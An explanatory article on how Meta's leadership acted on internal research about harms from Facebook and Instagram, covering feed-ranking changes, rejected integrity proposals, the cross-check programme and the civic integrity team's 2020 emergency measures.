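# How Meta's leadership acted on internal research showing harm from its products

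## How Meta studied harm and who decided what to do

Meta Platforms is the American company that runs Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. It was called Facebook until October 2021. About 3.58 billion people used its apps on an average day in December 2025, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which goes to shareholders before their annual meeting. Nearly all its income comes from the advertisements those people see.

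For about a decade, Meta has employed researchers to study how its products affect users and public life, and integrity staff to find and reduce harms on its platforms, such as misinformation, harassment and exploitation. Both groups have proposed changes to the products. Executives adopted some, weakened or delayed some, and rejected others. Outsiders know about the rejections mainly from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021, and from lawsuits that came to trial in 2026.

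### The research

The simplest method is the user survey, in which researchers ask people what they have encountered on the app or how it makes them feel. Surveys measure how common an experience is but don't identify its cause, because a teenager who uses Instagram a lot and feels bad may feel bad for other reasons.

An A/B test gives better evidence of cause, because the company makes a change for a random group of users and compares them with users who did not get it. For Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, for instance, a team working on societal violence planned to test three changes to the ranking of posts to see which most reduced inflammatory content. The test would run for a month on 3% of users in most of the countries the team rated most at risk, with another 1% as the control group.

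In a deactivation study, some users stop using a platform for a set time, and researchers compare their well-being with that of people who kept using it. This tests the whole product at once, so researchers can learn little from it about which feature causes the harm.

In content audits, staff examine posts rather than users. They may check a sample of views to estimate prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content, which is the company's main public measure of harm. Or they may follow recommendations to see what content they lead to. Haugen told senators in October 2021 that staff had confirmed in this way that Instagram's algorithms could lead a user to content promoting anorexia. The Senate Commerce Committee printed the hearing as *Protecting Kids Online* (2023).

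*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a working paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, counts 19 internal studies of teenagers' health in the leaked documents, with 70 distinct recommendations.

### From a finding to a launch

One of those recommendations, to hide "like" counts, followed the usual path from researchers to a product team. Facebook's researchers knew that teenagers worried about how many likes their posts received. A product team built Project Daisy, a version of the apps that hid the count from everyone except the post's author. The company announced it in November 2019 and tested it on Instagram and, in Australia only, on Facebook.

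Instagram users cared less about likes after the change, and people who tried it reported benefits for themselves and others. They also found it harder to tell which posts were popular. Revenue fell by 1.0% (±0.9 percentage points), and clicks on advertisements fell by about 0.9%. On Facebook, teenagers responded much as they had on Instagram, but older users had hardly worried about likes before the change. The effect on Facebook's revenue was too small for the test to detect.

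So Meta routinely considered commercial measures alongside well-being at the testing stage. Krishna Gade, an engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, described the procedure to Hao for *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021). Teams tried each new machine-learning model on a small subset of users and tracked engagement, which is use of the product such as likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too much, they discarded the model, whether it was meant to rank posts or to catch those that broke the rules. Teams also favoured L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days.

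A departing employee put the trade-off as a formula in a post of December 2020. Suppose, he wrote, that a team's goal is

engagement − β × prevalence

Here β is the weight the team gives to harm. The larger it is, the more engagement the team will give up to get rule-breaking content out of view. A team that drops a safety change because it reduces engagement by 1% has set an upper limit on β, even if nobody wrote down a value for it.

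A proposal that passed its tests then went to people outside the product team. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that every significant integrity change to ranking needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. Employees called the process "Eat Your Veggies". Disapproval from policy or communications staff could end a project.

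There were respectable reasons for such a review. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set it up, told the two reporters that engineers who were used to autonomy had perhaps overcorrected after the 2016 election and might let their politics influence the product. Guy Rosen, then the company's vice-president for integrity, defended the process in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020) as an answer to critics who had said technology companies failed to foresee how people would misuse their products.

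Inside the company, the objection was that the panel included the public policy department, which also had to keep governments friendly. In an internal Facebook note, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, the same departing employee wrote that this department reviewed significant news feed and recommendation launches and commonly blocked those that would hurt politically sensitive figures. He wanted a firewall between such reviews and government relations. One colleague replied that the company was already removing too much speech and that the employee had not weighed freedom of expression at all.

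Shepard said that if the reviewers could not agree, staff wrote up the different points of view and "they'd be raised up to Mark", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

Project Daisy hid like counts. The research team recommended dropping it on Facebook and, tentatively, launching it on Instagram in March 2020. A later document listed two options, going ahead with further research and adjustments or blocking the launch because the project missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, fourteen months later than recommended, as a setting that users had to switch on. The company explained that some people benefited from not seeing like counts and others found it annoying.

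Haugen told the senators that the teams responsible for growth worked apart from the teams responsible for reducing harm, and that new growth projects regularly undid hard-won safety changes that had already launched. The person who wrote the formula suspected this happened because managers still judged experiments by total engagement, so an engineer could earn credit by finding a new way to spread posts that a safety change had held back.

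### Who had the last word

Accounts differ on who made decisions at Meta. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told the same Senate subcommittee in 2021 that no one person made a decision such as whether to build an Instagram for children. Haugen said in a single exchange both that "The metrics make the decision" and that "the buck stops with Mark". These answers can both be true, since measurements settled most proposals before any executive saw them, and the contested ones went to executives. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, went further and testified in 2026 that product design changed only if Zuckerberg ordered it, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Zuckerberg also personally decided some matters outside product design, including how Facebook would answer the Vietnamese government's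 demands for censorship, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported.

Zuckerberg's formal power comes from Meta's share structure. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and he owns nearly all of Class B. According to a shareholder resolution published in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, he has 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. In May 2026, when he held about 3.42 billion votes, a proposal to give every share one vote got 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. The fund behind the proposal says that 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea a year earlier.

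Meta's board answers that the structure lets management think about the long term, and that a lead independent director counterbalances the chairman. But Zuckerberg's voting power lets him elect or replace every director by himself, so nobody can remove him over a product decision. He makes those decisions as chief executive, and his voting power does not explain any particular one.

Five other executives recur in these episodes.

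| Executive | Role and dates |
| --- | --- |
| Sheryl Sandberg | Chief operating officer, 2008–2022 |
| Joel Kaplan | Joined in 2011 to run US public policy; vice-president for global public policy from 2014; chief global affairs officer from January 2025 |
| Nick Clegg | Vice-president for global affairs from October 2018; president for global affairs from February 2022; left in 2025 |
| Adam Mosseri | Head of Instagram from October 2018 |
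| Guy Rosen | Vice-president for integrity at the time of the 2020 disputes; chief information security officer from 2022 |

Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, mattered most in the early disputes. He took a larger part in ranking decisions after conservatives accused Facebook in 2016 of suppressing their news. He told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process.

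### What counts as an override

An override occurs when someone with the authority to approve a change recommended by integrity or research staff refuses, reverses or weakens it. The term does not imply that the decision was wrong. If the staff were split, or thought the findings inconclusive and left the choice to their superiors, an executive who said no was settling a disagreement about weak evidence, which does not count as an override.

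Project Daisy is a borderline case of an override. On Facebook, Meta did not override the researchers, who advised against launching. On Instagram they advised in favour, but they called the case for it "a judgment call" that their findings did not strongly support. Meta delayed the feature and made it opt-in, which weakened an already weak recommendation. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* is harsher about this than the definition of an override requires. It objects that, with the feature off by default, teenagers who would never have turned it on missed its benefit.

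Instagram had banned some face-altering filters, and its policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they gathered data on harm to teenage girls. According to emails from a 2026 trial, reported by The Express Tribune, Clegg warned that lifting the ban would bring accusations of "putting growth over responsibility". Mosseri and Zuckerberg preferred to lift it and keep the filters out of Instagram's recommendations. The emails described that option as a notable risk to well-being with a lower impact on user growth.

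Zuckerberg explained the decision by testifying that he had not seen enough evidence of harm and had a "high bar" for limiting what people could express (Education Week, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer answered that all 18 outside experts whom Meta consulted had raised concerns. Yet one executive who opposed the decision had largely agreed that the evidence was limited. In an email quoted by California Insider, she wrote that hard data on cause might take many years or never come, and that she hoped for "a moderately protective stance" in the meantime. The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about what to do while the evidence was thin, and the people with authority overrode the staff's advice.

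### Where the evidence comes from

Haugen leaked more than 1,300 documents. They are good evidence of what employees found and recommended, because employees wrote them for one another and before the lawsuits. They are weaker evidence of why an executive rejected a recommendation, since executives often gave their reasons in meetings. They are also a selection, because Haugen chose what to take and reporters chose what to write about. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues then published documents in batches in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, after a committee of outside experts helped review and redact them. The redactions were meant partly to protect junior employees and partly to hide the company's methods for fighting crimes such as sex trafficking.

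Meta also selects which evidence it presents. After Horwitz and Seetharaman reported on blocked proposals, Rosen complained that they had used "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against". He listed measures that Facebook had adopted, including independent fact-checking from December 2016 and limits on which groups it recommended. The list is a useful corrective, but Rosen was the executive in charge of these measures and he included only successes.

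Sworn testimony can supply reasons that documents lack, and opposing lawyers can test it. But witnesses forget, and they have reputations and sometimes money at stake. Lawyers also choose which parts of a recorded interview a court will see. Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's lawyers described recorded testimony from Zuckerberg and Mosseri as the centrepiece of their case.

During discovery, each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant internal documents. This reaches further than any leak because the company cannot hold documents back just because they are embarrassing. One federal judge has coordinated discovery for roughly 3,000 lawsuits over social media addiction, according to Stanford Report's *What's at Stake in the Meta Trial* (2026). But the public mostly sees what lawyers show a jury, and plaintiffs choose documents that damage Meta. At a trial in Oakland in August 2026,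 they showed a passage about regulation that included the words "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Instagram's director of product design testified several times that he did not remember whether he had written it, Fortune (2026) reported. This shows that the sentence was in a document, but very little about who held that view or whether anyone acted on it.

Findings by juries and judges carry the most weight because they come after both sides have argued, but they answer legal questions. The states' consumer-protection claims in Oakland depended on whether Meta deceived the public by saying its platforms were safe for teenagers when its own research indicated otherwise. A finding for the states on that point would not establish how many teenagers Instagram had harmed. The jury's verdict was also to be advisory, with the judge deciding liability.

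All four kinds of evidence come from conflict, and nobody has a reason to leak or sue over a proposal that executives quietly accepted. Some other proposals were dropped too early to leave a record. Hao reported that employees whose pay and reviews depended on completed projects learned to drop the ones that met resistance. One former researcher told her that his team had proposed to stop optimising for engagement alone when users showed signs of depression; a Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal. The surviving record can therefore show that executives overrode a particular proposal, but not what share of all safety proposals they refused.

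## Polarization, feed ranking and prominent users, 2016–2020

### Extremist groups and hyperactive users

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups on the platform. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small set of hyperactive users had far more influence in them than other members. Lee also found that Facebook's recommendation tools, chiefly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover", accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups, according to the presentation that Horwitz and Seetharaman described. Other employees told the two reporters that the problem also existed outside Germany and in other products.

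Facebook was steering people into extremist groups, and it could have stopped. Lee wrote, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem." The 64% is a share of joins, so it does not show how many of those people would have found the groups without help. It also does not show that the tools favoured extremist groups, because recommendations may have supplied a similar share of joins to other groups, such as those about gardening.

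During 2017 and 2018, Facebook put engineers and researchers from several departments on a task force named Common Ground. Chris Cox, then chief product officer and a top deputy to Zuckerberg, championed both the task force and the new integrity teams. Common Ground focused on the vilification of opponents and ruled out trying to change people's beliefs, police their opinions or stop their arguments. Its data scientists had noticed that some groups, often ones about a hobby, brought people of different backgrounds together, while others seemed to breed hostility and falsehoods. They proposed that Facebook suggest a wider range of groups than people would normally come across. They also proposed that when a hot-button issue derailed a group, such as two members of a parenting group fighting about vaccination, the moderators could open a temporary subgroup for the argument or limit how often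 people posted about it.

In mid-2018 the team warned that features like these might lower engagement. It called some of them "antigrowth" and wrote that Facebook would have to take a moral stance. Kaplan called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic", according to people who heard him. Negative reviews from his policy staff ended work on a system for classifying hyperpolarized content, and the "Eat Your Veggies" panel stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait.

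The best-documented proposal came from Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system and joined in January 2017 to lead the news feed's integrity team. Facebook's ranking learned from engagement, so a person who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts influenced it more than a person who engaged with 15. Hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than average. Some were on the platform up to 20 hours a day, which suggested they were bots or were run by people working in shifts.

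Uribe's team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts that such accounts disproportionately favoured. Content popular on the far right and far left would have lost the most reach, and users in the middle would have gained influence. Data scientists also expected the change to help against spam and manipulation like Russia's attempt in 2016.

Kaplan and other senior executives objected. According to people familiar with his comments, Kaplan asked what would happen if a Girl Scout troop became super-sharers to promote its cookies. He later said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The objection to this design is fair, since a rule based only on how much people share will affect sincere users as well as fake ones. Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* sets out a narrower rule, under which the company reduces the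 reach of people who boost posts artificially, for instance by pushing the same content through many seemingly unconnected accounts. That rule would not affect the troop, but it would also spare a genuine partisan who posts for 20 hours a day, whose influence Uribe had wanted to reduce too.

The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who heard both sides in a short meeting. He told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%, and asked it not to bring him anything like that again. Horwitz and Seetharaman heard this from people briefed on the meeting; Uribe confirmed only that he had advocated the proposal. Uribe left within the year. He said he was frustrated by executives' narrow focus on how integrity changes would affect American politics.

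Other projects also survived in part. Facebook began to promote news stories that drew engagement from a broad range of users, and it penalised publishers that repeatedly shared false news. In September 2018, managers told the news feed staff that priorities were moving from "societal good to individual value". If users wanted to see hostile posts about groups they disliked, and the posts broke no specific rule, Facebook would not suppress them. Cox left several months later over the company's turn toward encrypted messaging, and Common Ground disbanded.

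Rosen replied publicly the day after the article appeared in May 2020. He wrote that the research had informed dozens of other changes, and that Facebook had reduced potentially polarizing content "sometimes at the expense of revenues". His objection to the coverage had some merit, because an early version of The Wall Street Journal's podcast *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020) contained the false claim that executives had taken no steps, which the paper later removed. But Rosen did not mention the 64% figure or Sparing Sharing, and he did not explain any particular refusal.

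The limits on group recommendations that Rosen had listed did not solve the problem Lee found. In August 2020, Facebook staff examined leading American groups and found that they had grown quickly by combining passionate super-users with Facebook's recruitment tools, according to reporting quoted by Election Law Blog. Most were on the right, though "Suburban Housewives Against Trump" was near the top. One group, which staff suspected of having Macedonian ties, gained more than a million members within two months. Facebook had also taken down more hate speech from it than from any other American group, and removed the group itself in September. According to Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook*, the company later announced that it would stop recommending political groups altogether.

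The best evidence that the rejected proposals would not have reduced polarization comes from experiments that outside academics conducted with the company around the 2020 election. Participants who were shown less content from sources that shared their views became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, and the reduction had no detectable effect on polarization, attitudes or beliefs, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). This is the company's own summary, but the result does count against the broad charge that Facebook's feed was polarizing people. It is much less relevant to Lee's finding, which concerned who joined extremist groups, or to the use of Sparing Sharing against spam and manipulation.

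### Meaningful social interactions

While the Common Ground team was at work, Facebook made a much larger change to the news feed. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the feed would prioritize posts that started conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Zuckerberg cited research showing that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

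He did not mention that comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, or that people had for years been posting less about their own lives. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that staff feared users might eventually leave. The public and private motives were compatible because, as an employee explained in a training video, people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

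Meaningful social interactions, or MSI, was a points system. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare also counted if it included a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points according to how close the people were, by 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give the same scale, except for event replies.

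Staff chose these numbers in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries, who cared more about whom they interacted with than about how. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A reshare with a comment of a few words still got 30 points. A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had run three tests on users before the launch.

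To rank a post, Facebook had to predict interactions that had not happened yet, and it predicted two kinds. "Upstream" interactions were the viewer's own. "Downstream" interactions were those of people further along, if the viewer passed the post on. The departing employee who wrote about engagement and prevalence in December 2020 put the relation this way in the same internal Facebook posts:

score = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

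An ordinary demotion lowers γ₁, which shrinks the whole score. Removing the downstream term means setting γ₂ to zero.

Take an invented post in which a friend attacks a local politician. Suppose Facebook predicts a 10% chance that the viewer will like it, an 8% chance of an emoji reaction, a 2% chance of a significant comment and a 2% chance of a reshare without text. The upstream score is

0.10 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 30 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.2

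Suppose a reshare would go to a group and draw five significant comments and ten reactions there. The comments and reactions would be worth 5 × 30 + 10 × 5 = 200 points, halved to 100 because the people are only members of the same group. If the reshare has a 2% chance of happening, the downstream score is 2.0. If both γs equal 1, the post scores 3.2 with the downstream term and 1.2 without it.

A photo of another friend's new bicycle scores 2.0 upstream, and because nobody will reshare it, its total is 2.0 with or without the term. The attack therefore ranks above the photo only when the term is in use, although the viewer's interest in each post stays the same. The real system had many more inputs, but this is the behaviour that worried the data scientists.

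MSI at first helped the company by slowing the fall in comments and mostly raising the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, but a November 2019 research note seen by Metz records more time spent looking at the feed. Facebook quickly adjusted MSI where it hurt growth. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the company mixed MSI with more video.

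In the summer of 2018 many users told Facebook's surveyors that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a stake in the ranking because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic. But a Facebook researcher checked, and found in November that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern was widespread among them. This was a correlation, and an upsetting story might attract both clicks and angry comments, but it meant that a publisher could profit from anger.

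In April 2019 two researchers reported what political parties in several countries had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the ranking change. Spanish parties said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. This evidence is harder to weigh, because parties have an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, and Spain had just been through the Catalan independence crisis. Even so, it is an odd thing to volunteer to the company, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, later answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, which is true but does not address whether the ranking change made parties nastier.

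Facebook's feed ranking gave the "angry" reaction five points, the same as the other emoji reactions, and a staff member had asked whether this would fill the feed with controversy. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight to 1.5 and then, in the autumn of 2020, to zero. Users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not fall, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The effect of the original weight is easy to exaggerate, because people used "love", which carried the same weight, about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to a July 2020 proposal, staff had also consulted colleagues in communications on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend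 in public.

Reshares were the larger problem, and data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. In April 2019 one proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach viewers who neither follow nor are friends with the original author. Other data scientists then focused on the downstream term in the feed's ranking formula. In early tests on civic and health posts, reducing that term reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in the spring of 2020.

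Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to all content. Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In April 2020 she reported his answer to colleagues, writing that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She said he was open to testing, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

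Stepanov's note is better evidence than the recollections of the Sparing Sharing meeting, because Stepanov had given the briefing and wrote the note for people who needed to act on it. It records an override and a reason for it, though in Stepanov's words rather than the decision-maker's. The condition was also nearly circular. Facebook had added the downstream term to its ranking to raise MSI, so removing it would be expected to lower MSI somewhat, and the staff's complaint was that MSI counted the wrong things. But a drop was not certain, since cutting the angry reaction's weight to zero a few months later had no effect on activity.

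A serious technical argument supported Zuckerberg's position, though no record shows that he used it. The departing employee, himself a critic of the policy department, thought that penalising all downstream sharing was inefficient because it demoted harmless posts that people love to share as much as false ones. He argued that Facebook could reduce misinformation more for the same loss of engagement by demoting posts in proportion to how likely they were to be misinformation. Predicted downstream sharing would then fall automatically, since demoted posts spread less. He admitted that he had not followed the discussion closely.

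His argument depends on having good classifiers. The team planning the *Big Levers* experiment lacked them, so it wanted to remove the term for all content in at-risk countries as an emergency measure. The team explained in an internal Facebook note that the civic classifier had poor coverage in many of those countries. Limiting the change to posts that software recognised as civic or health content therefore left the biggest gaps in some of the places where violence was most likely.

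In May 2020, a month after Stepanov's note, Rosen listed the 2018 ranking change first among the steps Facebook had taken against polarization. This had some internal support, as one memo found that content from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But by then Facebook's data scientists had been writing for well over a year that the change had the opposite effect on politics and news. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

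### Were policy staff protecting fairness?

Kaplan's department had good reason, unrelated to engagement, to ask whether a neutral-looking rule would affect one side more. Integrity staff had found that the American far right had a larger network of accounts and publishers than the far left, and outside observers saw the same. Even a rule that ignored politics, such as one against clickbait headlines, would therefore take more reach from conservatives in total. Republican leaders were already complaining. Ronna McDaniel, Kevin McCarthy and Brad Parscale met Facebook executives, including Kaplan, in June 2018, and Parscale told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing conservative content.

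Unequal effects don't prove unfairness, however, because an even-handed rule against clickbait will affect one side more if that side posts more of it. The policy staff should be judged on whether they applied their concern consistently, and most of the record indicates that they did not.

Sparing Sharing would have hurt both political extremes. Uribe agreed that proposals like his affected conservatives more in the United States, but said the opposite was true in other countries. Any assessment of fairness to Facebook's users as a whole would have had to include those countries. The MSI change, a rougher comparison, was followed by a 46% loss of traffic for the right-wing site Breitbart in the first half of 2018, against 12% for ABC News and 13% for BuzzFeed, and Facebook kept the change. These figures can't be treated as a measure of bias, because too many other things affect a website's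 traffic (Topix, a site known for local forums, lost 53%), but disparities of this kind stopped other projects.

In an internal Facebook memo on political influence, a departing employee described how public policy staff intervened in early 2020 to exempt publishers from penalties for repeatedly sharing misinformation. In the United States, he found, they had acted almost exclusively on behalf of conservative publishers, including Breitbart and PragerU. The reason given in one request was that the publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had publicly made accusations of bias before. This reflects a worry about retaliation, since concern for equal treatment would have led staff to look for liberal publishers in the same position or enforce the rule on everyone.

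Similarly, in July 2020 someone vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations because producers who lost reach might accuse Facebook of bias "against certain political entities" during the election. The objection did not address whether the changes treated those producers unfairly. In India, Facebook's public policy head raised the likely political fallout of punishing a politician who, according to the memo, regularly posted hate speech. A Facebook spokesman acknowledged that she had raised this concern but said it was not the only factor.

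The memo is one critic's selection, and not all of his examples are clear-cut. In 2019 Republican senators complained about a "false" rating on a video's claim that abortion is never medically necessary, and Facebook then exempted the video from fact-checking. The International Fact-Checking Network upheld the rating but found that the checkers should have disclosed their links to advocacy groups, so the senators' complaint had some merit.

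Another colleague gave perhaps the most honest defence, writing that following the employee's advice might "hasten our own demise" and so put at risk the good that Facebook did elsewhere. Angry governments can tax a company, ban it or break it up. Executives have reason to weigh that risk, but it has little to do with fairness between political groups, and the company did not cite it publicly. Unlike a concern for equal effects, fear of powerful critics explains both the American exemptions and the Indian case.

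### Cross-check

Facebook also protected individual accounts, on a much larger scale. The company removed most users' posts if its systems judged that they broke the rules, but posts by users on a cross-check list stayed up while they waited for further human review. This was meant to avoid embarrassing or damaging mistakes, such as deleting a journalist's report from a war zone.

In 2019 Facebook reviewed the practice in a document it marked as confidential between lawyer and client. The reviewers found widespread favouritism that was "not publicly defensible" and called the company's conduct "a breach of trust". Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes them as writing, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Some employees tried to limit the system, but it grew to include at least 5.8 million users in 2020, according to the original newspaper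 report, quoted by Election Law Blog.

Most of the content that cross-check flagged for a second review never got one, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*. In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted nude photos of a woman without her consent, and cross-check at first prevented moderators from removing them. Up to 56 million users saw the photos, according to Conservative Daily News' *Facebook Exempts Popular And Celebrity Accounts From Its Rules, Internal Documents Show*, a partisan site's account of the same newspaper report. The lists included politicians from both parties, among them Donald Trump and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, but in some races Facebook favoured the incumbent by listing them and leaving out the challenger.

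Facebook funds an Oversight Board, a nominally independent body that rules on its content decisions and advises on policy. The Board came across cross-check while considering Trump's suspension from the platform, and later accused the company of not being "fully forthcoming" about the programme, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. The newspaper, using the documents that Haugen later disclosed, reported that Facebook had misled both the Board and the public.

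Within days of that report in September 2021, the Board said it would look into the matter. About a week later, Clegg (2021) wrote in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* that Facebook was "proactively" asking for the Board's advice. He conceded that the system was not perfect and defended its purpose, but did not mention the 2019 review.

The Oversight Board published its opinion on cross-check in December 2022. It accepted that mistaken enforcement was a real problem, since Meta made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day and would make a million mistakes a day even with 99% accuracy. But the Board found that cross-check seemed to serve business interests more directly than the human rights commitments Meta had cited. Meta told the Board that decisions on listed users' posts could take more than five days on average, during which the posts stayed fully visible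 and were likely to spread most. Listed users' posts were also more likely to reach reviewers who could apply exceptions and consider context, so they had a better chance of staying up.

Meta had given the Board no information showing that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. If the company did not track this, it could not know whether cross-check was preventing mistakes, as it was meant to.

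In the year before the opinion, Meta wrote criteria for the lists, cut the number of employees who could add names, and started annual audits. It also extended a form of cross-check to all users, using software to select posts it might be about to remove by mistake. This partly addresses the complaint about unequal treatment, though listed users kept their automatic place in the queue.

The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023 Clegg announced that Meta would carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, was still studying one, and would take no further action on five. These labels somewhat overstate what Meta agreed to do. In its detailed answers, Meta listed the recommendation that more than one employee approve each new name as partly accepted, but it declined to add a second person because of the cost and offered audits and training instead. The Board also asked Meta to hide or remove severe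 violations while they awaited review. Meta listed this as fully accepted, but said only that it already removed some "extremely high severity" content and would explore further options.

One of the Board's requests closely resembled the firewall that the departing employee had wanted in 2020. The Board asked Meta to keep business considerations out of decisions on content of human rights or public importance, and not to have the team in charge report to public policy or government relations. Meta replied that business considerations would "always be inherent" to its work. Its operations department owned the lists and reported separately from public policy, but operations staff still consulted public policy on cross-check decisions.

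Meta refused outright to publicly mark the accounts of listed politicians and business partners, arguing that a mark would attract attackers and false reports. It also declined to tell users who reported a listed account's post that special procedures applied. The security argument has some merit for a human rights activist but much less for a head of government, whom anyone would expect to be on such a list. Meta also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while they waited for review. It gave no security reason for this, saying only that it already reported overall prevalence and had no plans to share this kind of data. Overall prevalence doesn't show how much of the harm came from delays that Meta chose to allow.

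The company committed to eliminating the backlog on the list-based reviews and to publishing an annual report on cross-check, but it did not promise which numbers the report would include. It renamed the list-based reviews in April 2024. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, a New Mexico jury watched Zuckerberg answer questions about cross-check and found in September 2026 that Meta had misled the public about its policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation.

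## The civic integrity team and its disbanding in December 2020

The civic integrity team was the part of Facebook's integrity staff that worked on elections and politics. Facebook began building defences against election interference in 2017, after learning how Russia had used the platform in 2016. By late 2020 the team had about 300 members, according to The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*. Samidh Chakrabarti led the team and reported to Rosen.

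Other integrity staff usually specialised in one kind of abuse, such as spam, or one part of the product, such as groups. Civic integrity dealt with political harm wherever it occurred, from false claims about voting to politicians' posts and Facebook's influence in fragile countries such as Myanmar. It therefore kept asking other teams for product changes, which often would have slowed growth somewhat, and it needed final approval from the public policy department.

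Relations were poor as a result. Much of the evidence comes from *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the 2021 attack, which the committee never published. The staff were critical of Facebook, but they had company documents and could question employees. They found that Rosen had told Chakrabarti in a performance review to have "zero drama" in his work with other departments, which Chakrabarti took as a veiled warning against dissent. Chakrabarti had also suggested on the company's message board that the people who write content rules should work separately from public policy. He said Rosen later told him that such talk "did not befit a leader at the company".

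### The emergency measures

For the 2020 election, the team prepared 63 break-glass measures, temporary limits on the spread of content for use in a crisis. The team had to win over sceptics, including Zuckerberg.

One data scientist thought the best tool against hate speech was proportional demotion. Software estimates the probability *p* that a post breaks a rule, and Facebook lowers the post's ranking score in proportion:

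new score = old score × (1 − p)

A post that is 10% likely to be hate speech loses 10% of its score. Facebook had a reason to act on such weak suspicion, because its software could rarely identify hate speech with confidence. The company deleted posts automatically only if 95% of such deletions would be correct, a standard that caught about 1% of hate speech. The data scientist wrote that if Facebook wanted to catch even 10%, fewer than a quarter of its deletions would be correct.

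If users write 1,000 hateful posts, Facebook deletes about ten of them at the strict standard, and almost no innocent posts. To delete 100, it would also have to delete more than 300 innocent posts. Moving those 300 slightly down people's feeds does much less damage than deleting them, and the data scientist estimated that demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as Facebook was then deleting.

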